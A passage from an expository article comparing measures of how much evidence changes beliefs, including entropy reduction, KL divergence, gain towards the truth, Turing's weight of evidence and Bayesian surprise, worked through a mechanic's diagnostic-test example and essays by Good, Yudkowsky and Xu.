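| "Occurred or not" | 0.124 | 0.124 | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |

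The last measure gives both results the same value because the test has only two outcomes, and learning whether one of them occurred is the same as learning the result. All four measures are additive in a weaker sense, since they can be split over the parts of a question, as in "Is it A?" followed by "Which of the others?"

Bezzi's example is a rat running along a track divided into six places. One cell in the rat's brain is silent in five of them and fires about 20 times a second in the sixth, with some random variation. We observe where the rat is and want to know how fast the cell is firing. The sixth place is the least informative by entropy reduction, and its value can even be negative, because the firing rate is certain to be zero everywhere else. It is by far the most informative by the other three measures. One of those three would suit an experimenter looking for the place that the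 cell responds to, while entropy reduction would suit someone who wants to know where the cell's behaviour is most predictable. Bezzi concludes that there is no single right definition and that the choice should depend on what one is studying.

### Confidence and truth

Suppose the cause really is C. The mechanic initially favoured A, and a positive result lowers the probability of A by 30 percentage points. Measured by entropy reduction, the result is a loss of 0.17 bits, because the probability is now spread more evenly. But the mechanic has moved in the right direction, and the gain towards the truth is 0.68 bits.

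If the cause is still C but the result is negative, the mechanic becomes more confident in A, which is wrong, and the probability of C falls from 0.125 to 0.09. Entropy falls by 0.26 bits, but the gain towards the truth is −0.46 bits. Entropy depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, so it can fall even when the mechanic becomes more confident in a wrong hypothesis.

KL divergence also fails to distinguish learning the truth from being misled. Enßlin (2025), in *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain*, gives the example of Alice, who knows that a coin shows heads, and Bob, who has no idea. If Alice convinces Bob that it shows tails, the KL divergence of his new beliefs from his old ones is 1 bit, the same as if she had told the truth. Enßlin calls this the "apparent information gain". The gain towards the truth is minus infinity, because Bob now gives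 heads a probability of 0, which no evidence can raise by Bayes' rule. If Bob were only 99 per cent convinced, the entropy reduction and the KL divergence would both be 0.92 bits. His gain towards the truth would be log2(0.01/0.5) ≈ −5.64 bits, so he would need 5.64 bits towards the truth to get back to where he started.

The infinite penalty is hard to dispute when someone has really ruled out the truth, even if it can look excessive. The usual safeguard is what Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which Duersch and Catanach cite. Under this rule, one rules out a possibility only if it is logically false.

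Someone can reason correctly and still have a negative gain towards the truth. The mechanic who got a negative result on a machine with fault C applied Bayes' rule correctly and was unlucky. Conversely, someone who becomes certain of D on a whim gains 3 bits if D happens to be the cause. A single value measures only how far a belief moved towards or away from the truth, so it takes many values to distinguish skill from luck.

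The more serious limitation is that measuring the gain requires knowing the answer. Until the mechanic opens the machine, they can only estimate the gain. The natural estimate is the average of log2(posterior/prior) over their current beliefs, which is KL divergence. So KL divergence is a learner's estimate of their gain towards the truth, assuming their posterior is right.

Duersch and Catanach build their theory on this relationship. They start from a few requirements, including that information should be an expectation under the best-justified beliefs available and that it should add up over independent questions. These lead to a single formula, in which r stands for the best-justified beliefs:

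Σ r(h) log2 [new probability of h / old probability of h]

If r is the posterior, the gain is the KL divergence. If r is certainty about the true answer, it is the gain towards the truth. Since r changes as more evidence arrives, the gain from an old observation changes too. The mechanic's positive result gave a gain of 0.28 bits when it was observed. If the mechanic then opens the machine and finds fault A, the gain from that result changes to −1.32 bits, and if the fault is C, it changes to 0.68 bits. They treat entropy reduction as a difference in uncertainty, not as a measure of information gained.

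Their example of a mislabelled digit shows the advantage. KL divergence and entropy reduction both give 3.02 bits for the classifier's prediction, whether or not the label is right. Their formula gives −7.11 bits with the false label, 3, and 3.25 bits with the correct label, 0. A strongly negative value is a warning that either the prediction or the label is wrong.

Enßlin arrives at the same formula by a different route, as the information that would have been gained by moving all the way to an ideal state of belief, minus what is still missing after the actual update. The ideal state may itself be uncertain, which makes the measure usable when nobody knows the answer but someone has reasoned better than the learner. Suppose an apprentice with the mechanic's prior sees the positive result and overreacts, cutting A to 5 per cent and leaving B, C and D in their old proportions. By KL divergence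 the apprentice has gained 0.71 bits, far more than the mechanic's 0.28. Averaged over the mechanic's correct posterior instead, the apprentice's gain is

0.2 × log2 0.1 + 0.8 × log2 1.9 ≈ −0.664 + 0.741 = 0.076 bits,

or about 27 per cent of what the result could have given. Enßlin calls this ratio cognitive fidelity. An apprentice who cut A to 1 per cent would score −0.34 bits and would have done better to ignore the test.

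Forgetting can be measured the same way. The old beliefs are then the ideal ones, so the gain is at most zero. A mechanic who forgot the repair records and went back to 1/4 for each cause would lose 0.25 bits, which is how much experience had reduced the entropy.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic scoring rule, long used in forecasting, gives a forecaster log2 of the probability they assigned to whatever turned out to be true, which is minus the surprisal of the answer. The gain towards the truth from an observation is the forecaster's score after it minus their score before it. If the cause is B, the mechanic's prior scores log2 0.25 = −2 and the posterior after a positive result scores log2 0.4 ≈ −1.32, so the gain is 0.68.

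This connection matters because, under the logarithmic rule, people get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes the probabilities p but reports q expects to lose the KL divergence of p from q, which is zero only if the two are the same. If the mechanic reported the apprentice's exaggerated probabilities after the positive result, the expected loss would be 0.20 bits, the difference between 0.278 and 0.076.

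The other two measures would make bad incentives. A mechanic paid by entropy reduction could earn the full 1.75 bits by declaring certainty about any cause without examining the machine. Payment by KL divergence would be worse, because declaring certainty about an improbable cause such as D would earn 3 bits. Both measures are fine for describing an honest update. When the learner has a reason to look good, or nobody can check that the stated probabilities follow from the evidence, only gain towards the truth is safe to use.

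### Surprise

KL divergence is also used in psychology, where it is called "surprise". *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) defines the surprise in a piece of data as the KL divergence between an observer's posterior and prior. This surprise is easy to confuse with surprisal, which doesn't require any beliefs to change.

Television static, or "snow", shows how surprisal differs from surprise in Baldi's sense. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, asks why snow, the most boring of all programmes, carries the most information by Shannon's measure. Each frame of random dots is extremely improbable, so its surprisal is very high. When the snow first appears, it is also surprising in Baldi's sense, because the viewer expected a picture and has to change their mind. A few seconds later the viewer expects random dots, so seeing more of them changes no beliefs and Baldi's surprise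 is zero.

Surprise, the KL divergence, equals the observation's surprisal minus the posterior-weighted average of its surprisal under each hypothesis. For the positive test result this is 1.678 − (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.278 bits. Surprise therefore never exceeds surprisal, and the two are equal only when every hypothesis that remains possible made the observation certain. An event during the repair that had one chance in a thousand under every cause has a surprisal of about 10 bits and a surprise of 0. Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* uses this point against methods that flag any improbable data as important, because an outlier that is equally improbable under two hypotheses is useless for choosing between them.

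The "wow" is a proposed unit for a twofold change in the probability of one hypothesis. When the true hypothesis doubles in probability, the change of one wow equals a gain of 1 bit towards the truth.

To test whether surprise attracts attention, Itti and Baldi recorded where eight people looked while watching 50 video clips, and analysed 10,192 rapid eye movements. Of these, 72 per cent went to places that were more surprising than average, rising to 84 per cent for movements on which all four viewers of a clip agreed. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20 per cent better than the next best of the six measures they tried. They calculated surprise from the beliefs of a simple model of colour, orientation and motion in small patches of the image, so it didn't reflect the viewers' own expectations about the story. One of the rival measures was entropy, but it was the entropy of the image patch,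 not of beliefs, so the experiment leaves open whether people's eyes follow KL divergence or entropy reduction in their beliefs.

Baldi rejected entropy reduction in 2002 because its sign can vary. At that stage he also reversed the divergence, averaging log2(prior/posterior) over the prior. For the mechanic's test this gives 0.32 bits for a positive result and 0.06 for a negative one, which average to 0.139 instead of 0.124. The reversed divergence also becomes infinite whenever evidence rules out a hypothesis, even a false one. The later papers average over the posterior, so anyone comparing published figures for "surprise" has to check which distribution was used for the average.

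Papers use the names for these quantities inconsistently. *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) reserves "information gain" for entropy reduction and "surprise" for KL divergence, and notes that an earlier paper had called the KL divergence "information gain". It is safest to give the formula with any reported number of bits.

### Choosing a measure

The weight of evidence compares just two hypotheses, and none of these measures can replace it. The positive result has a weight of 2 bits against A relative to any other cause. For beliefs over a whole list of answers, the choice among these measures depends on the purpose and on what is known.

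| Purpose | Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking how much uncertainty is left to remove | Entropy reduction | Prior and posterior |
| Measuring how far one result changed someone's beliefs, especially about a continuous quantity | KL divergence | Prior and posterior |
| Checking whether beliefs moved in the right direction | Gain towards the truth | Prior, posterior and the true answer |
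| Checking an approximate or careless update when the answer is unknown | Gain towards the truth, averaged over better-justified beliefs | Prior, posterior and the better-justified beliefs |
| Deciding whether a test is worth running | Expected information gain | Prior, and the probability of each result under each hypothesis |

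## How much evidence a belief needs

The mechanic's positive test result had a weight of 2 bits against fault A. Weight of evidence is the measure to use for working out how much evidence would justify a belief, because it adds directly to the odds someone started with. The odds on a hypothesis H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule is

log2 (posterior odds) = log2 (prior odds) + log2 [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)].

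The last term is the weight of evidence. The rule comes from writing Bayes' rule once for H and once for "not H" and dividing one by the other, which cancels P(e). The mechanic began with even odds on A, or 0 bits. A positive result is a quarter as probable with fault A as without it, so it adds −2 bits. The odds become 1 to 4, which is the 20 per cent probability found earlier.

The amount of evidence a belief needs is the gap between the log-odds someone has and the log-odds they want.

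| Log-odds (bits) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| 7 | 128 to 1 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 99.9999% |

A hypothesis that starts at odds of a thousand to one against needs about 10 bits of evidence to reach a 50 per cent probability and about 17 to pass 99 per cent.

The weight also depends on which alternatives "not H" includes. For fault B, the positive result gives 2 bits of evidence if the only rival is A, 0 bits if the only rival is C, and 1 bit against all three rivals together. A has two thirds of the probability of "not B", so the result has a probability of 2/3 × 1/8 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/4 if the fault isn't B, and 1/2 if it is. According to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023), codebreakers at Bletchley Park needed this kind of averaging when a message could be one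 of several types.

### Turing's units and Good's theory

Turing's unit, the ban, is the weight of evidence that multiplies the odds by 10. It equals about 3.32 bits, the same as Shannon's decimal digit. A deciban is a tenth of a ban and multiplies the odds by about 1.26, so one bit is about 3.01 decibans.

The name comes from Banbury, the town where printers produced the sheets for Banburismus, a procedure Turing had devised against the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. The machine used three wheels from a set of eight, which allowed 336 orders, too many for the codebreakers' search machines to try. Zabell explains that Banburismus could identify the right-hand wheel, which left 42 orders. That is an eightfold reduction, or 3 bits.

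When Good arrived in 1941, the entries on the sheets were in decibans, written like "3.6". He proposed using whole numbers of half-decibans instead, which saved writing and eyestrain. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), he described a deciban or half-deciban as about the smallest change in weight of evidence that people can perceive intuitively. One deciban raises a probability from 50 per cent to just under 56 per cent. Forensic scientists still use the scale but call the units decibels. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) cites evidence that people combine log ratios more easily than ratios or probabilities.

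Good spent much of his later career defending the measure. His 1985 survey, *Weight of Evidence*, derives it from a few requirements. The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. These requirements make the weight a function of the likelihood ratio, and the function has to be a logarithm if the weights of successive pieces of evidence are to add up. Some philosophers had instead measured support by the rise in probability. Good objected that this treats a move from 1/2 to 3/4 the same as a move from 3/4 to 1, although the first takes 1.58 bits and no finite number of bits is enough for the second.

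The philosopher T. Seidenfeld thought these weights were useless as a guide to belief, because the same evidence can favour one claim and count against another that has become equivalent to it. Suppose two coin tosses are linked so that each has an even chance of heads, but both land heads only 5 per cent of the time. Once the first lands heads, "both are heads" and "the second is heads" are equivalent, and each has a probability of 10 per cent. The evidence weighs 1.08 bits in favour of "both are heads", which started at 5 per cent, and 3.17 bits against "the second is heads", which started at 50 per cent. Good replied that the weight is added to the initial log-odds, which were different for the two claims. He was right, but this also means that a weight alone cannot determine what to believe.

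Good also warned against inferring the weight of evidence from significance tests. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and someone draws a ball 90,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets black 45,300 times. If 50 of the balls are black, the expected number is 45,000 with a standard deviation of 150. The result is two standard deviations too high, and a conventional test rejects the 50-ball hypothesis at the 5 per cent level. But the nearest alternative, 51 black balls, predicts 45,900, which is four standard deviations above the result. The draws favour 50 over 51 by a factor of about 400, or 8.7 bits.

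The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued, in an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman about Turing's paper, that likelihood ratios should be used to value empirical results. Gelman answered that codebreaking is a discrete problem, whereas most of his own problems have continuous unknowns and produce a posterior distribution instead of a few likelihood ratios. When a model does produce likelihood ratios, *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) requires them to be calibrated before they are interpreted as weight of evidence. Reports of 3 bits, for example, should turn up eight times as often when the favoured hypothesis is true as when its rival is.

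### Finding one possibility among millions

Turing worked through a case with a tiny prior. Three messages in a new cipher all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, which could be chance or a rule of the cipher. Turing guessed a prior of 1 in 5,000,000 for the rule, or −22.3 bits. Without a rule, a given pair of letters appears in a given place once in 26² = 676 messages, so each message adds 9.4 bits of evidence for the rule. Two messages would leave the odds at 11 to 1 against the rule, but three bring them to about 60 to 1 in favor.

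Turing then called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it considers only two explanations, a fixed rule and pure chance. VG might instead be the rule for that day only, or stand for a common pair of letters such as TH. Either would also explain the three messages, and the calculation gives no odds against either.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, imagines a lottery in which players pick six numbers out of seventy, so the complete list of possibilities has 131,115,985 combinations. A black box always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. Other boxes do the same, and their errors are independent. The likelihood ratio of a beep is 4 to 1, so each box that beeps adds 2 bits of evidence that the combination is the winner.

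| Boxes that beep | Bits of evidence | Losing tickets expected to pass | Odds on a ticket that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 131,115,984 | 1 to 131,115,984 |
| 1 | 2 | 32,778,996 | 1 to 32,778,996 |
| 10 | 20 | 125 | 1 to 125 |
| 13 | 26 | 1.95 | about 1 to 2 |
| 14 | 28 | 0.49 | about 2 to 1 |
| 17 | 34 | 0.008 | about 130 to 1 |

Reaching even odds takes log2 131,115,984 ≈ 26.97 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky rounds the odds after 14 boxes to 2 to 1, so he gets 128 to 1 after 17 boxes.

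A losing ticket has only one chance in a million of passing ten boxes, but there are so many losing tickets that about 125 of them would pass. A player who stops at the first ticket to pass will therefore probably have a losing one. More generally, the probability that a false hypothesis gets K bits or more in its favour is at most 2 to the power of −K (Good, *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*). The more false hypotheses someone tests, the more bits a hypothesis needs before it is credible.

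The player might still be wise to buy the ticket. One reader pointed out that a 1 in 132 chance (if 20 bits is rounded to a million to one) is an excellent bet at lottery prices. The number of bits needed to act differs from the number needed to believe something, because whether to act depends on what there is to win or lose.

Another reader disputed the claim that evidence of 131,115,985 to 1 gives only an even chance of winning. Suppose a player runs every combination through a filter of that strength and picks at random among those that pass. On average, one losing combination passes. The probability that none passes is 0.368, and the player then wins for certain. The probability that exactly one passes is also 0.368, and the chance of winning is then 1/2. Two pass with probability 0.184, leaving a 1/3 chance. Averaging over all the cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives a 63.2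 per cent chance of winning. In general, if λ losing combinations pass on average, the chance is (1 − e^−λ)/λ, which for 14 boxes is 79.1 per cent instead of 2/3.

Both figures are right, but for different situations. The even chance applies to someone who tests a single ticket and sees it pass. If many lotteries used this filter, half of all the tickets that passed would be winners. The 63 per cent is an average over lotteries, which gives a lottery with five passing tickets the same weight as a lottery with one.

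### Two kinds of bits

Yudkowsky's essay introduces the bit with a different example, in which someone reports that an outcome with a probability of 1/8 has happened. The report conveys 3 bits. A reader, AlexMennen, complained that the rest of the essay measures something else. The report raises the probability of the outcome from 1/8 to 1, so the gain towards the truth is 3 bits. But if the report is infallible, its weight of evidence is infinite, because nobody would have made it if the outcome had not happened.

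A second reader, Perplexed, saw no problem, since physicists measure both kinetic and potential energy in joules. AlexMennen replied that a joule of one converts into a joule of the other, but the two counts of bits give different values for the same change of belief. The difference can be large, as in the lottery example.

| Change in the probability of the winning ticket | Gain towards the truth (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
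|---|---|---|
| From 1/131,115,985 to 1/2 | 25.97 | 26.97 |
| From 1/2 to 131/132 | 0.99 | 7.03 |
| From 131/132 to 1 | 0.01 | Infinite |
| Total | 26.97 | Infinite |

The total gain of 26.97 bits equals the entropy of the lottery before the draw. Reducing entropy by about 27 bits is therefore enough to reach certainty, although no finite weight of evidence is enough.

An equation in Good's list connects the two columns. The weight of evidence for H equals log2 (posterior/prior) for H minus the same quantity for "not H". In the first row, the probability that the ticket is a loser falls from almost 1 to 1/2, a change of −1 bit, so the weight of evidence is 25.97 − (−1) = 26.97 bits. In the third row, that probability falls to 0, a change of minus infinity, so the weight of evidence is infinite.

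AlexMennen was right that the essay's definition and its lottery calculation use different quantities, and Perplexed eventually agreed that the passage could have been clearer. The lottery calculation is sound because it uses weight of evidence throughout. The two quantities differ by at most 1 bit until a hypothesis reaches an even chance, so the slip is easy to miss. Even Good was inconsistent about what to call the weight. He thought "information" was historically misleading, since codebreakers had used the weight before Shannon's work, but his own 1950 book had offered "amount of information" as an alternative name.

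### Does finding the right theory prove you had the evidence?

In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations disagreed with the theory, he replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct."

Yudkowsky defends this reply in *Einstein's Arrogance*. Picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits. With only 20 bits, a theorist would still have about a hundred candidates and no reason to favour the right one. Even a hunch needs enough evidence, because a brain cannot single out the right answer using information it doesn't have. So when Einstein wrote down the correct equations, he must already have had enough evidence to give them roughly an even chance of being right. It would also be a strange coincidence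 if he had only just enough. If the theory took 29.3 bits to find, 29.5 bits would leave it barely above an even chance, while a few more bits would make it nearly certain. Since people use evidence inefficiently, Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein probably had far more than he needed.

The argument is weakest where it infers that someone who found a theory must have had enough evidence for it. Someone could also pick one theory out of 134 million by tossing a coin 27 times, with no evidence at all. In the comments on *Einstein's Arrogance*, Robin Hanson objected that most theorists who think they are right are wrong, and that Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Tarleton asked whether people often propose complex theories that turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky answered that they do, but not quintillions of them for every right one, and that even if the ratio is ten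 to one, those who guess well must have had massive evidence.

That answer rules out blind luck, but it doesn't justify Einstein's confidence. Moving the odds from 1 to 100 million to 1 to 10 takes about 23 bits, which is a great deal of evidence. But a theorist with exactly that much should give the theory a probability of only 9 per cent, and would need another 10 bits to reach 99 per cent.

The number of people searching also matters, because people can work on an idea before it has an even chance of being right. Suppose 200 physicists each have 20 bits of evidence, and each picks one of the hundred remaining candidates at random. The probability that at least one of them picks the right theory is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent, even though each has grounds for only 1 per cent confidence in their choice.

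Einstein's remark is also famous because he turned out to be right, and few people collect the equally confident remarks of theorists who were wrong. One reader tried to allow for this with Bayes' rule, assuming that one theorist in a thousand has enough evidence to be 95 per cent sure and that the others guess blindly among 100 million theories. On those assumptions, a theorist who turns out to be right almost certainly had enough evidence. But the assumptions leave out theorists with partial evidence. If 99 others in the thousand have enough to be right one time in 11, they produce 9 right theories for every 0.95 from the well-informed theorist. A theorist who turns out to be right then has less than a 10 per cent chance of having had enough evidence. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson is more convincing. He points out that Einstein had already been right once, about special relativity, which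 makes it more likely that Einstein was well-informed.

Some readers thought 100 million theories was far too many, because few equations satisfy the constraints that physicists already accepted. Yudkowsky replied that those constraints came from observation, so they count towards the evidence Einstein had. A more damaging objection was that bias could have led Einstein to misjudge his evidence. If there was a 50 per cent chance that he had seriously misjudged it, nobody should have been much more than 50 per cent confident in the theory, however many bits he thought he had. An eclipse observation would therefore test his judgement as well as the theory.

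The quality of the test determines how much a contrary result should have shaken Einstein's confidence. One reader cited reports that Eddington's raw data were nearly worthless. Suppose Einstein had 10 bits in favour of the theory and a contrary result from poor photographs gave 4 bits against it. The odds would still be 64 to 1 in the theory's favour. Einstein's reply is reasonable on those numbers, but an accurate measurement could have given far more than 10 bits against the theory.

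### Strong evidence from ordinary sources

People often get nearly 27 bits of evidence from a single sentence. In *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Mark Xu recalls telling someone his name. The prior odds that a person is called Mark Xu are at best one to a million, and afterwards the listener would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said "Mark Xu". The likelihood ratio is therefore 20 million to 1, or about 24 bits. A Wikipedia page naming a country's capital is similarly strong evidence.

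Xu extends the point to people's beliefs about their own abilities. He writes that to be 50 per cent sure of being among the top 1 per cent of stock traders, one needs evidence of only 200 to 1, which might be easy to get. (It actually takes 99 to 1, and 200 to 1 gives about 67 per cent.) This example is much less convincing than the one about his name, because plenty of mediocre traders have records that look good, whereas someone with a different name would almost never say "Mark Xu".

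The parody *weak evidence is common* replaces the question in Xu's essay, which asks someone's name, with "Are you evil?" The answer "no" gives at most about 1 bit of evidence, because an evil person would say it too. If 99 per cent of good people and 95 per cent of evil people answer "no", the answer gives 0.06 bits of evidence that the person is good. The parody's serious conclusion is that strong evidence is common when the source is mostly honest and there are thousands of possible answers, and that weak evidence is common when the source may lie, especially on yes-or-no questions. One reader added that the same "no" is fairly strong evidence for a different claim, that the speaker knows English.

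Several people thought Xu's figure of 24 bits left something out. Duncan Sabien called the figure false and the example badly oversimplified. Guy Srinivasan suggested that it omitted bad faith. A small probability that the speaker is lying looks negligible next to 24 bits, but it may be what the listener most needs to know about. Marcello Herreshoff showed how deception limits the evidence a driving licence can provide. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of a random victim's licence. In a population of a billion, about 1,000 people are really called Mark Xu, and about one of the million thieves carries a Mark Xu licence. Seeing the licence raises the odds that its holder is really called Mark Xu from one in a million to about 1,000 to 1 in favour, which is 30 bits of evidence. Inspecting driving licences can't raise the odds any further, because the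 forgery would pass every time.

Forensic evidence is limited in the same way. If an innocent person's fingerprint would match by chance one time in a million, a match appears to be worth 20 bits. If the laboratory also reports a false match once in a thousand cases, the match is worth only about 10 bits. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* therefore includes laboratory error in the likelihood ratio. It also points out that a match concerns only who left the print, not whether that person is guilty.

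A statement can be improbable and still believable. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people rightly believe a friend who reads out a jumbled one. Perfect order is as probable as any other order if someone shuffled the pack, but far more probable if nobody did. One reply to Xu used this example, from the philosopher William MacAskill, to explain why a stranger who claims to be Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, is less believable than one who claims to be Mark Xu. A joker or a liar is much more likely to choose the famous name.

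Satvik Beri, who works in data science, said that a major cause of overconfidence is that people add up many small pieces of evidence and overlook the correlations between them. For example, when a trader makes money for twelve months in a row, the last eleven months may add very little evidence of skill to the first, because markets can favour one strategy for a long time.

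## Adding up a sequence of updates

When evidence arrives in several pieces, a learner applies Bayes' rule to one piece at a time. The posterior after each piece becomes the prior for the next, and the learner records the bits gained at every step. Only some of the quantities defined so far add up correctly over the steps.

### Two positive results

After the first test comes out positive, the mechanic runs a second test of the same design, which also comes out positive. The two tests err independently, so whatever the first result was, the second is positive with probability 1/8 if the cause is A and 1/2 if it is B, C or D.

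The mechanic starts from the posterior after the first test: 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying by the probabilities of a positive result gives 0.025, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.425. Dividing by that sum gives 1/17 for A, 8/17 for B, and 4/17 each for C and D. The entropy rose from 1.75 bits to 1.92 after the first test, then fell to 1.73 after the second.

| Measure (bits) | First result | Second result | Sum of the steps | Start to end |
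|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction | −0.172 | 0.187 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| KL divergence | 0.278 | 0.117 | 0.395 | 0.677 |
| Gain towards the truth if the cause is B | 0.678 | 0.234 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

In the top and bottom rows, the steps add up to the total, apart from rounding. Entropy reduction adds up because the sum telescopes, meaning that the intermediate entropy cancels: (H0 − H1) + (H1 − H2) = H0 − H2. The gain towards the truth adds up because the intermediate probability cancels in the same way.

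The KL divergences of successive updates don't generally sum to the KL divergence of the whole update, because each step averages over a different posterior. The first result changed the log-probability of A by −1.32 bits and that of every other cause by +0.68 bits. These changes average 0.278 bits under the beliefs the mechanic held at the time (0.2 and 0.8), but 0.560 bits under the final beliefs (1/17 and 16/17). Adding the second result's 0.117 bits gives 0.395 in the first case and the full 0.677 in the second. The first result is worth 0.282 bits more under the final beliefs because the second test confirmed it. Duersch and Catanach's rule of averaging over the best current beliefs makes the same correction.

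DeWeese and Meister rejected KL divergence for this reason, but Hobson and Cheng (1973), in *A Comparison of the Shannon and Kullback Information Measures*, had counted the same property as an advantage. They wrote that if someone's beliefs change and then change back, something happened at each step but the overall gain is zero, so the steps should not add up. They also considered a die. Learning that the result is even gives 1 bit, and then learning that it is a four or a six gives another 0.585 bits. The sum is log2 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which is also the KL divergence from start to end. But if the second report withdraws the first and says only that the result is two or more, the second step has an infinite KL divergence, because it makes three and five possible again after the first report had excluded them, while the divergence from start to end is only 0.263 bits.

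Hobson and Cheng concluded that KL divergences add up exactly when the data do. Their theorem covers cases where the first piece of data still holds as a fixed constraint after the second arrives, as with the four or six. It doesn't cover the mechanic's tests, which are noisy. The two test results support each other as well as any two results could, but their KL divergences still don't add up.

When evidence is infallible and the prior is uniform, surprisal, entropy reduction, KL divergence and gain towards the truth all give the same number of bits for each update, and these add up over a sequence. *Using Information Entropy To Make Choices / Choose Experiments* (2025) describes a search for a submarine hidden in one of four cells. A miss on the first guess gives 0.415 bits, and a hit on the second then gives 1.585. If the second guess also misses, it gives 0.585 bits, and the third guess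 gives 1 bit whether it hits or misses. Every path to the submarine adds up to 2 bits.

### The chain rule and the credit for each item

Averages over all possible results always add up. For two observations E1 and E2 that bear on a question H, the chain rule for expected information gain is

I(H; E1, E2) = I(H; E1) + I(H; E2 | E1).

The last term is the expected gain from E2 for someone who already knows E1, averaged over the possible results of E1. The mechanic's first test had an expected gain of 0.124 bits. The second has an expected gain of 0.075 bits after a positive first result and 0.119 bits after a negative one, for an average of 0.105 bits when weighted by probability. Before running either test, the mechanic can therefore expect to gain about 0.23 bits from the pair.

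The second, identical test adds less information than the first because the first result helps to predict the second. When tests err independently, the shortfall (here 0.019 bits) is exactly the information that one result gives about the other. For the values to add up, the results must also be unrelated overall, as they are in a version of Bezzi's rat experiment with 12 equally likely places on the track. The cell fires only in two neighbouring places, and the timing of its activity shows whether the place has an odd or an even number. Firing or silence gives 0.65 bits about the rat's position, the timing gives 1 bit, and together they give 1.65 bits.

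Adding up values that are all measured from the original prior can even produce a probability above 1. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, the two being equally likely at first, and two tosses both land heads. The first head raises the probability of the 90-per-cent coin from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Adding 0.85 bits for each head would multiply 0.5 by 1.8 twice, giving a probability of 1.62. The second head actually raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.988, a gain of only 0.13 bits.

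How much credit an item of evidence gets depends on when it arrives. Whichever of the mechanic's two positive results comes first has an entropy reduction of −0.17 bits, and the other has 0.19. Similarly, if someone learns that a die shows more than 3 and then that it shows a six, the first report gives 1 bit and the second 1.585. In the opposite order, "six" gives all 2.585 bits and "more than 3" gives nothing. The total is the same, but the contribution of "more than 3" is defined only for a given order. Averaging over both orders would give it half a bit, but that is only a convention for sharing credit.

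Weight of evidence avoids this problem when it compares two specific hypotheses and the errors are independent. Each positive result then adds 2 bits in favour of B over A, whether it comes first or second. The problem remains when the alternative is a mixture, such as all the causes other than B. The first positive result gives 1 bit in favour of B over that mixture, but the second gives only 0.415 bits, because the first has reduced A's share of the mixture.

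Items can also be worth more together than apart. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* contrasts two extreme cases. If two sources are both exact copies of the answer, either is enough and the other adds nothing, which is pure redundancy. The opposite case, synergy, occurs with the exclusive-or, a function that gives 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin out of sight, and the question is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin leaves the probability of a match at 1/2, so either coin alone gives 0 bits. Seeing both gives 1 bit, all of it credited to whichever coin is seen second. A well-encrypted message and its key work the same way, since each can be useless without the other.

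Most pairs of sources have both redundancy and synergy. In an example adapted from the same paper, a machine has one of three equally likely faults. One infallible test shows whether it is the first fault, and another shows whether it is the second. Each test alone has an expected gain of 0.918 bits, but together they give log2 3 = 1.585 bits, which is 0.252 less than the sum. The paper splits the total into 0.585 bits of redundancy, 1/3 of a bit that only one test gives, 1/3 that only the other gives, and 1/3 of synergy. The shortfall of 0.252 bits is the redundancy minus the synergy, and the chain rule gives only this difference.

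The split depends on how one defines redundancy. Here it is the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each possible answer, averaged over the answers. This compares amounts without checking whether the sources give the same information. If the question is how two independent coins both landed, each coin gives 1 bit about each of the four possible answers, so the redundancy comes out as 1 bit even though the coins are unrelated. Researchers have since proposed many other definitions, and *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) still addresses the overlap of redundancy and synergy.

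### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the second positive result is just the first one, copied by a colleague onto another form. A mechanic who doesn't know this will update twice and reduce the probability of A to 1/17, or 6 per cent, when the evidence supports only 20 per cent. With ten forms, nine of them copies, the mechanic would count 20 bits against A and put the odds against it at about a million to one, even though the evidence is worth only 2 bits.

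The correct rule conditions the probability of each new item on the earlier ones as well as on the hypothesis:

P(h | e1, e2) is proportional to P(h) × P(e1 | h) × P(e2 | h, e1).

If the colleague always copies, the second form will read "positive" with probability 1 whatever the cause is, so the last factor is the same for every hypothesis and the posterior doesn't change. If the colleague copies half of the time and otherwise runs a fresh test, the second "positive" has a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 0.5625 under A and 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75 under the other causes. The likelihood ratio is 3 to 4, so the second form provides 0.415 bits of evidence against A instead of 2, and the probability of A falls from 20 per cent to 15.8. In practice, it is hard to find out how often people copy, because sources such as two newspapers quoting the same press release rarely disclose it.

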